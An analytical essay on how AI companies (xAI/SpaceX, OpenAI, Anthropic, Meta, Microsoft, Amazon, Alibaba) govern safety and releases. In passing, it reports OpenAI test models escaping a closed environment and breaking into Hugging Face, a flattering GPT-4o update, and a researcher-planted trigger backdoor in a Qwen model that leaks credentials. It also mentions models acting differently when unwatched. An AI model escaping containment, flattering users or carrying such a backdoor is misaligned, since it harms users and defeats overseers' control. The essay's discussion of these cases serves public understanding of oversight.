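On his third day of testimony, Musk admitted that xAI had, to some extent, distilled OpenAI's models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) calls the practice common but increasingly frowned upon, and adds that the United States has accused China of industrial espionage for doing it. The admission is awkward for Musk's lawsuit and for his theory of safety. He founded xAI partly because he thought other companies trained their models to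 be politically correct, and a model trained on ChatGPT's answers is likely to pick up some of ChatGPT's habits.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had been comfortable with a for-profit OpenAI while he expected to control it. Over hours of questioning, Savitt implied that Musk became more worried about safety whenever someone else was in charge. OpenAI had an interest in making this argument, but it fits much of the history. Musk warned about DeepMind when Google was buying it, and about OpenAI's direction after he left. His support for regulation doesn't fit as well, because new rules would have applied to xAI too.

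Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he also said Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children when he died. Musk's lawyers used testimony from several former OpenAI colleagues to attack Altman's honesty, and raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman owned shares. Altman said he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

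On 18 May, after three weeks of trial, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued after the legal deadline, known as the statute of limitations. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims against OpenAI. The court did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity, so the verdict does not settle which side was right about the company's mission.

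### Inside SpaceX

SpaceX's purchase of xAI, which had bought X (formerly Twitter) a year earlier, took effect on 2 February 2026. The combined company was worth $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The reasoning resembled that of Musk's 2018 Tesla proposal, in which a laboratory that needed billions of dollars a year would join a business that could supply them.

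SpaceX also plans to use its rockets to put data centres in orbit, where they could run on sunlight. It expects to launch the first of these satellites as early as 2028 and says it may eventually need up to a million of them. If that works, Musk would have a source of compute that Google could not easily match, but SpaceX warns investors that nobody has ever operated AI computers in orbit. For now, it rents spare compute on Earth to Anthropic. Musk is therefore helping a stronger competitor to Google than xAI has been so far, although Google is also an investor in Anthropic.

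In its prospectus of 3 June, SpaceX says that Grok's "Spicy" mode for images and "Unhinged" mode for voice carry a heightened risk of explicit content, misinformation and nonconsensual sexual imagery. Regulators and police in several countries are investigating allegations that the company's AI products created such images, including sexualized images of children. The Irish data protection authority opened a large inquiry in February, and SpaceX says it has already lost access to some markets. Zeff and Dave report that the company set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints about sexualized images.

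The prospectus also lists hacking, stolen model weights and false answers as risks. But its warnings about Grok and the AI business don't mention the possibility of AI killing everyone, which Musk had described to a jury five weeks earlier. Companies write these warnings largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the omission isn't good evidence that he has changed his mind. The prospectus does discuss human extinction elsewhere, saying that people should settle other planets to avoid the fate of the dinosaurs and presenting AI as a way to get there faster.

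Some critics thought investors needed to know more. In May former OpenAI employees wrote to them about "unpriced risks" from xAI's poor safety record, according to an article republished by Encode, an advocacy group. In June SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's IPO filing omitted the departures of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The prospectus warns of "leadership turnover" and "employee attrition" only in general terms.

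In 2023 Musk argued that xAI could be more honest than its rivals because it wasn't publicly traded and didn't have to please the market. That advantage formally ended when SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June, but Musk holds 82% of the votes and can still ignore other investors. Each of his Class B shares carries ten votes, and holders of that class alone elect just over half of the board. He is also allowed to own or run businesses that compete with SpaceX, and he has no duty to offer it the opportunities he finds.

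Musk now has at SpaceX the kind of control that Sutskever and Brockman refused to give him at OpenAI. A shareholder who thought Grok was dangerous would have very few ways to object. To sue the directors on the company's behalf, shareholders must hold 3% of the stock, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, they must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and seek support from the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds only about 18% of the votes, so shareholders could not meet the 67% requirement without seeking his support.

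## OpenAI and Anthropic, which lead in order to steer

OpenAI and Anthropic were each started by people who did not trust the company then in front. OpenAI's founders feared Google. Five years later, in 2020, seven people quit OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the two companies, both signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their reason for building the technology anyway goes roughly like this:

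1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not any one company takes part.
2. The companies at the front have the most influence over how it goes. They meet new dangers first, rivals copy their habits, and governments listen to them.
3. Some of those companies take the danger more seriously than others.
4. People who take it seriously should therefore be at the front.

OpenAI's 2018 charter says that advocating for safety would not be enough and that the company had to be at the cutting edge. Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet.

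The second step is partly right, since some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, and researchers need access to those models to study it. But a company three months behind the leader would encounter nearly the same dangers, and governments would still listen to it. The argument is therefore a better case for keeping up than for leading, although a company that needs customers and investors may struggle to keep up without trying to lead.

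Leading in order to steer also implies that a company should give way to an equally careful rival that gets ahead. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise is still on its website, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, criticizes the company for giving little sign of how it regards the promise today. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to name a rival it trusts that much, and one obvious candidate, Anthropic, is run by people who left OpenAI.

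### Releasing in steps

OpenAI's method is iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger models so that society can adjust and the company can learn from each one. It first tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to produce fake news. It published a small version in February and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

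In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI is safer than a sudden one, because people and governments can experience the technology, adapt to it and write rules while the stakes are still low. He admitted that the balance of benefits and risks could shift as models became more dangerous, and said OpenAI would then change its plans.

Real use also reveals flaws that testing misses. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million. Testers who hold 100,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If a million people each have ten conversations with the released model, it will happen about ten times, and someone will probably complain.

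A company can tolerate ten cases of an ordinary flaw in order to find it. But if a single case could help somebody start an epidemic, the company learns about the problem too late. Iterative deployment therefore works best when failures start small and can be reversed. It works less well for a model that behaves well while people are watching it closely and acts differently once they rely on it.

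An episode from April 2025 supports both sides. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. Users noticed quickly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days and changed its testing. But it could have caught the flaw before launch by listening to its expert testers, some of whom had felt that something was off. OpenAI released the update anyway because automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good.

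Another criticism is that releases speed up the race. ChatGPT gave society an early look at the technology, but it also set off Google's code red, which probably left society less time to adapt to whatever came next. OpenAI can answer that building AGI in secret and unveiling it all at once would be far worse. That is true, but a company can release models in steps and still wait longer between them.

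The method also does little to address the risks from unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public had no chance to adapt to these models gradually, because the harm came before they were released.

### The charity that kept control

When OpenAI added a for-profit arm, its nonprofit board kept control of it. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company restructured. OpenAI at first proposed that the nonprofit give up control. In May 2025, after public objections and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said the nonprofit would stay in charge. The two attorneys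 general let the restructuring go ahead that October in return for 20 concessions.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company. Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation controls the company through special shares, called Class N stock, which give it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and still choose the board. Gioino describes the Foundation as ceding 74% of its control, but that figure is the share of the company it doesn't own.

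Several of the concessions deal with safety, and few companies have accepted any as strict on paper. When the company's directors decide a safety or security matter, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee also oversees how the company develops and releases models, and can require it to reduce a risk or halt a release.

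Critics doubt that the Foundation is separate enough to use these powers. As of September, everyone on its board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the Foundation, and Not For Private Gain found in September that it hadn't yet. The two directors it had added sat on both boards, and both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

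The overlap matters less if directors follow the rule to consider only the mission, since they then have the same duty in both roles. But that depends on what counts as a safety or security decision, and Aguilar and Bracy say the company's articles of incorporation don't define the phrase. Halting a model that can design a virus would surely qualify, but a military contract might not. The campaigners want to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

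The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit makes grants. He had been asked about safety research, so he may still think the Foundation has an oversight role. But his description is odd, because the Foundation is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety.

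The concessions may not last either. Jesse Fried, a law professor who has compared OpenAI's structure with Anthropic's, told Fortune (2026) that if the structure lowered OpenAI's price in a stock market listing, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. But California's attorney general has confirmed to Aguilar and Bracy's coalition that his office is still investigating OpenAI, though Aguilar and Bracy don't say what the investigation covers.

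### A missing word and three closed teams

In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, released in November 2025, it said only that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, wrote that OpenAI was signalling that profits now came before safety. OpenAI says it changed its wording and approach to serve the same goal, and its online explanation of the mission still mentions safety.

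The change is less sudden than it looks, because the new wording closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter and the word "safely" entered the mission only in the 2022 filing, though earlier versions all promised safe AI technology in some form. Ebrahim makes a stronger point when he argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The restructuring makes this more important, because directors may now consider only the mission in a safety decision. A director who wanted an early release could argue that releasing a useful model sooner benefits all of humanity.

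OpenAI has also closed three teams that worked on long-term risks. The best known was the Superalignment team, which it set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The team lasted until May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised compute.

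Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. The company said it would spread the team's members across its research groups. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, so he now has an interest in how the two companies compare, but he made his criticism before he moved.

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, wrote as he left that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his research outside the industry. In February 2026 the company closed its small Mission Alignment team, made the team's leader its "chief futurist" and called the change a routine reorganization.

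OpenAI's defence has some merit. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may find problems earlier than a separate team would, and OpenAI still publishes research on controlling its models. But a separate team has a budget that outsiders can ask about and a leader who can object in public. OpenAI's failure to provide the compute it promised counts against it more than the team closures do, because researchers can continue their safety work after a reorganization if they have enough compute.

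### The race to the top

Anthropic accepts most of the reasoning behind iterative deployment, and it sells its models in much the same way. It adds a theory of how one company can improve the others, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In this theory, a company adopts a good practice, such as publishing the dangers it tests for, which helps it win customers and hire researchers. Rivals copy the practice to keep up, and the first company has to find a new way to stand out. By this reasoning, Anthropic should be pleased when it loses such an advantage, because everyone's models have become a little safer.

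The theory works only if safer models sell. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that they do, because businesses want models they can understand and control, and the same qualities are needed to avoid disaster.

Customers reward the kinds of safety that they can see and that protect them. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent figures, because those failures would hurt the bank. But it gains almost nothing when a model refuses to help a stranger make a nerve agent, and it can't tell whether a later model trained by the same methods would resist correction. The race to the top may therefore stop well short of preventing the worst dangers. Researchers could add some of the missing pressure, since they understand these dangers better than customers do and can choose where they work.

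The best evidence for the theory is the spread of safety frameworks, in which companies say what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were also pressing companies for such policies then, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain the spread. Companies can copy weaker practices too, and several have since loosened their pledges to pause development.

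The main objection to Anthropic is that it speeds up the race it warns about. Its early behaviour gave it a partial defence. It had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic said it began selling Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It didn't present holding back in this way as a permanent rule, and Claude now tops the rankings.

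Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, makes the objection harder to answer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets it to mean that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic wrote the prospectus for investors, so some of this is salesmanship. But the plan would speed up AI research, which Amodei's September essay said the industry needed to slow.

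Anthropic answers that if it stopped alone, its rivals would carry on and it would lose its influence over them. Its experience in 2022 gives this some support, since holding Claude back didn't stop OpenAI from starting the race a few months later, but that experience doesn't show that Anthropic has to be first.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation only weakly protects its mission. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and can replace any who give the public purpose more weight than shareholders want. Anthropic therefore gave the right to elect some directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

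The trust holds Class T shares, which have no financial value but let it elect and remove directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors the trust could elect would grow gradually. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and is meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

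By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats but had filled only three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the other directors as Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative, and notes that Dario, as chief executive, could break a tie. So if the trust's three directors had voted against a release that the other three supported, he would have decided it.

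Until the filing, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the trust. The prospectus and its attachments showed that the trust would share power with the founders after the listing. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four who agree can outvote every other shareholder. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Amodei therefore has much less personal power than Musk has at SpaceX.

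According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the trust still elects a majority of directors, but one of its seats needs additional approval. On a board of seven, that would leave the trust with three seats it could fill by itself, one short of a majority.

The founders can also overrule the trust if employees support them, thezvi reports. Employees vote on certain matters through another class of share, roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This gives Anthropic's staff and founders a formal way to overrule the people overseeing the company, which OpenAI's staff did in 2023 by threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman.

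Lawyers and safety advocates may judge such an override differently. Before the final rules were public, Fried's paper called Anthropic's structure the better of the two because a large majority of its investors could terminate the trust. This protects shareholders from trustees who run the company badly. It also makes the trust weakest when it has angered nearly all the investors, which is when a safety decision would most need the trust's support.

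Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that investors bought the shares anyway at $83 each in November, and that the price rose on 20 November to close at $88.91. They may approve of the mission, or they may not expect it to cost them much.

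The trust will matter more once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. thezvi expects it to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both have experience of risky decisions in large organizations, but neither is an AI researcher, whereas Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, is a professor of machine learning.

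### Who could stop a profitable release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could stop model releases, and it has at least delayed some. Kolter testified in May 2026 that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

This is sworn evidence, but it comes from the committee's chair in a case in which OpenAI was a defendant. In the published passages, he did not say which models were delayed or for how long. Because the committee met no pushback, it has not faced the hardest case, in which Altman insists on a launch and the committee still refuses. In 2023 a board lost a similar fight with Altman even though it had legal power over him.

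Under Anthropic's safety policy, Amodei and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risks have been assessed well enough and whether a model can go ahead. According to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so, which could take much longer than launching a model.

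As an important exception, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's model adds little risk because other companies' models unavoidably pose risks already. This claim closely resembles the "coming anyway" argument on which Anthropic was founded, and it is sensible to require a second opinion from people with no money at stake. However, management writes the report, so it has a good deal of influence over whether the report appears to rely on that claim.

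Anthropic has held models back, but there is no public example of the trust blocking a release that management wanted. The trustees may have agreed with every decision or objected in private. For now, there is better evidence of somebody using a check at OpenAI than at Anthropic, which is surprising given the two companies' reputations. OpenAI's directors also have the stricter duty, because they are supposed to disregard shareholders' interests, while Anthropic's must balance those interests against safety.

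The two companies also differ in who can act if the overseers fail. OpenAI made its promises to two attorneys general, who answer to the public and can investigate. At Anthropic, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they hold 10% of the relevant votes, alone or as a group, for at least a year before suing and until the case ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported before the listing, a 1% stake would cost about $15 billion. The trustees, the founders' company and Anthropic itself can also enforce the terms, but an outsider would most likely be complaining about them.

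A right to stop a release is also of little use if exercising it would ruin the company. Sharma suggests that before each launch a board should ask its finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay. Anthropic could probably survive one, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The greater harm would be losing its place at the front, which both companies say they need to make AI safer.

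Neither company's arrangements clearly cover the period before a release, when staff train and test a model. OpenAI's committee is supposed to oversee development as well, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the escapes from test environments that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required".

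## Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, which add AI to an existing business

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba were large businesses long before ChatGPT, and for them advanced AI first has to improve something they already sell. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell almost nothing except AI. Meta puts AI into its social networks and the advertising that pays for them. Microsoft adds it to office software, and Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba have long rented out computers on which customers can run it. The companies therefore have different worries. Meta would suffer if a rival owned the only good models and charged for access, while a cloud company has more reason to fear losing customers to a competitor with a better choice of models.

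### Meta's case for giving models away

For several years Meta was the largest American company to publish the weights of its best models, which it called Llama. By July 2024, people had downloaded Llama models 300 million times, according to NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model*. Mark Zuckerberg defended publishing the weights in a letter that month. He wrote that open models would stop power from concentrating in a few companies, and that researchers and regulators could scrutinize them more easily than closed ones. He also complained about Apple, whose rules and fees for iPhone apps had constrained Meta for years. He didn't want Meta to build its next products on a platform that somebody else controlled.

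The policy suited Meta's finances too. Meta lost little revenue by giving Llama away because it had no large cloud business through which to sell a model, as Zuckerberg has argued (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). When outside developers find a cheaper way to run an open model, Meta can also copy them. For a company that spends $20 billion a year on running models, a 10% saving is worth $2 billion.

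An incident in July 2026 supports the argument about power. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The owner of a closed model decides which uses to allow, and a company under attack may not have time to apply for an exception.

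Outside scrutiny helps less than it might seem to, because a model's weights are billions of numbers that can't be read like source code, and most developers don't publish the training data. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When given its trigger, the altered model leaked a software project's credentials. The researchers thought that almost none of the tools companies now use would have detected the backdoor. They could run the experiment only because Alibaba had published the weights, which also helps attackers exploit the same weakness.

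### A release that nobody can recall

OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days of releasing it. If it had published the weights, every copy would have stayed in use until its owner deleted it. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia warn in a joint paper, summarized by Help Net Security, that fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) can weaken its protections without making it worse at its tasks. A company that sells access to a model can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can't do that for a copy on someone else's computer. Meta advertises that its largest recent open model runs entirely on two desktop Macs.

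Zuckerberg argues that wide distribution is itself a protection. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He thinks the same applies to hacking, and that if everyone has AI that finds security flaws, defenders will fix the flaws first because they have more compute than criminals.

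The argument works best where defence is about as easy as attack. With software, a programmer can fix a flaw once and send the update to every user. But an attacker who releases a biological virus has to succeed only once, while defenders must develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. If 100 million people had a capable model without safeguards, and one in ten million of them used it to try to start an epidemic, there would be ten attempts, even if everyone else had good intentions.

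Zuckerberg is less sure of himself on biology. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble. He wants governments to control the physical materials, and says companies should adjust their strategy if harmful examples emerge. Controls on materials make sense whatever companies publish, but a company can adjust later only for models whose weights it has kept private.

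The danger a release adds also depends on what people can already download. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Meta's best open model behind two Chinese models released in July and August. A criminal looking for the strongest free model therefore already had better options, and Meta's release probably added little risk. But every company except the first can use this defence, and it doesn't establish whether the first release was safe. The American government isn't checking either. The Straits Times reported in August that the Trump administration had told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, although these are the models that developers can't withdraw after release.

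### Meta closes its best models

Meta's 2025 models disappointed, and Zuckerberg rebuilt its AI work around a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He recruited Alexandr Wang to lead it as part of a $14 billion investment in Wang's company, Scale AI (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). In a July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg named the goal "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that knows its user deeply and helps with that person's own aims. He also wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

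Meta released the unit's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Fortune (2026) judged it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, since few people could use it outside Meta's own apps. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported two days earlier that Meta planned to publish versions of its new models later, after deciding which parts to keep proprietary and checking that the versions added no new level of safety risk. Meta published a small model, Muse Glimmer, in August and a much larger one, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October.

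Meta's best models remain closed. On 12 October, it launched Muse Wonder through its developer service and its coding product, and said the model would come to its consumer app later, starting with paying subscribers (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later, Wang said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing safety and capabilities (quoted in Constantin, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, 2026).

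The safety reason is that Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder, without safeguards, would pose a high risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). With safeguards in place, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. If Meta published the weights, any safeguards that run on its servers would no longer apply, and users could try to train away the rest. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and found that the model met the thresholds in the company's own framework, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

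Meta also has a commercial reason to withhold the weights of Muse Wonder. It now sells access to the model, and if it published the weights, cloud companies could sell the same model for less. Zuckerberg's old argument that giving models away costs Meta nothing no longer applies to its best ones. Even Muse Spark Open comes with conditions. Lambert reports that products using it must display the words "Built with Muse", and that companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate licence to deploy it. Criminals won't obey these terms, even if honest businesses do.

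About five weeks before Wang's announcement, Zuckerberg said it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. His statement is compatible with Wang's policy, because a company can let everyone use a model without publishing its weights, though Constantin calls the two close to opposites. But Meta has given up its stronger promise of 2024. A company that only rents out access can change the price or the rules whenever it likes, which was Zuckerberg's complaint about Apple.

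Zuckerberg thinks a balance of power would also protect against loss of control of AI. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict, so safety has to come from many AI systems that serve different people and check one another. He admits that self-improving AI could upset this balance, because it might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each data centre. He proposes that Meta and others use enough compute on self-improvement to stay competitive and give the large majority to ordinary users.

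His own figure makes that balance look fragile. If a self-improving system with 2% of the world's compute became 100 times as efficient and its method was not shared, it would have about twice the effective compute of everyone else combined. For the balance to hold, several companies would have to reach this stage at nearly the same time. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) what makes Meta think anyone could control something so much more capable than people.

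Zuckerberg also expects widespread adoption to prove that the problem is solved, since billions of people won't use AI agents they don't trust. But popularity is poor evidence that a model is safe. A flattering version of GPT-4o did well in a trial with users before its flattery caused problems.

Mark Zuckerberg has promised one new check, under which Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He encourages rivals to do the same. The proposal would give outsiders more formal power over releases than they have at SpaceX, but he controls Meta through super-voting shares and could replace directors who used this power against his wishes.

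### Microsoft's limits on superintelligence

Microsoft entered advanced AI by investing in OpenAI, starting in 2019, and building OpenAI's GPT models into its search engine, office software and programming tools. This gave it frontier AI without its own frontier laboratory, but the deal barred it from pursuing AGI independently and capped the computation it could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Fortune (2025) that this was "a big limitation" for a company of its size.

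Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The new terms let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, while keeping its right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032. Early the next month, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented this as a sign that the company intended to catch up.

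Suleyman defines "humanist superintelligence" as advanced AI that stays controllable, aligned and in the service of humanity. Almost any laboratory would endorse that aim, but his position is more distinctive in what he would give up. Suleyman (2025), in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, rejects a system that can improve itself endlessly and escape control to pursue whatever purpose it eventually arrives at. He wants superintelligence in particular domains instead, which seems to rule out a single system that is superhuman at everything. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

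The reasoning is partly right, because a system that outperforms every doctor at diagnosis but can't rewrite itself or run a company has fewer ways to escape human control. But domains are hard to keep separate. Programming is the most awkward one for Microsoft, which sells coding tools, because a system that writes software better than any person can help write its own successor.

Suleyman's limits have also done Microsoft little harm so far, because they apply only to the models it builds itself. It can still sell OpenAI's models, which OpenAI develops under its own rules, and as a large shareholder in OpenAI it profits if those models succeed. The limits will be harder to keep if Microsoft's own models come close to the best and Zuckerberg is right that a laboratory without self-improving AI will fall behind.

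### Amazon as a supplier

Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others alongside Amazon's own Nova models, and Amazon designs its own chips to make running them cheaper. It is also a large investor in Anthropic. Customers pay Amazon for computing regardless of which developer is ahead. This is less risky than relying on a single model, because the lead has changed often since 2024.

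The approach has some advantages for safety. A customer who finds one model unreliable can switch to another without changing cloud providers. Amazon could also refuse to host a dangerous model, just as it cut off the social network Parler in January 2021 for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. But it has a strong reason not to, since it earns more as people use more AI and the customer could rent computers elsewhere. Its published safety framework covers the models it develops, not those it hosts.

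Open-weight models make it even less clear who is responsible. People can get Muse Spark Open through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that a business running such a model on its own may have to supply the controls a provider would otherwise supply. A hospital that downloads Muse Spark Open could assume that Meta or the cloud company is watching for misuse when neither is.

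Outsiders also have less information about Microsoft and Amazon than about the other large companies, because the Future of Life Institute doesn't assess either of the two in its index.

### Alibaba and the Chinese rules

Alibaba rents out computers too, which largely explains why it gives away its Qwen models. Anyone may download one, but a business needs somewhere to run it, and Alibaba Cloud is an obvious choice in China. Publishing the weights also wins over foreign companies that would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese service, because they can run the model on their own machines. American export controls give Alibaba another reason, since it would struggle to get enough advanced chips to serve the whole world itself. Constantin reports that Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin in October that open source was Europe's only route to independence. Open models do offer Europe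 that benefit, but Alibaba also has a commercial interest in promoting them.

Alibaba used to keep its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. By August 2026, The Straits Times listed Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models, so Alibaba was opening its flagship models while Meta was closing its own.

Alibaba has not published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Alibaba's rating mainly reflected Chinese regulation rather than its own leadership on safety. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep it from producing banned content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the government. An accompanying standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from undermining the state to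 discrimination and breaches of privacy.

These rules are stronger in one way than an American company's voluntary policy, because Alibaba can't rewrite the law when a deadline approaches. But they mostly concern what a chatbot tells people in China. They exempt research and models that a company hasn't offered to the Chinese public, so they would not have covered a case like OpenAI's, in which unreleased models escaped from a test. They also can't control a copy that someone abroad downloads and alters. Alibaba hasn't published any threshold at which it would withhold a model's weights.

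The reviewers say that leaving the existential risks of highly advanced AI entirely to the government is "complete passivity." But they credit Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

### Money from elsewhere

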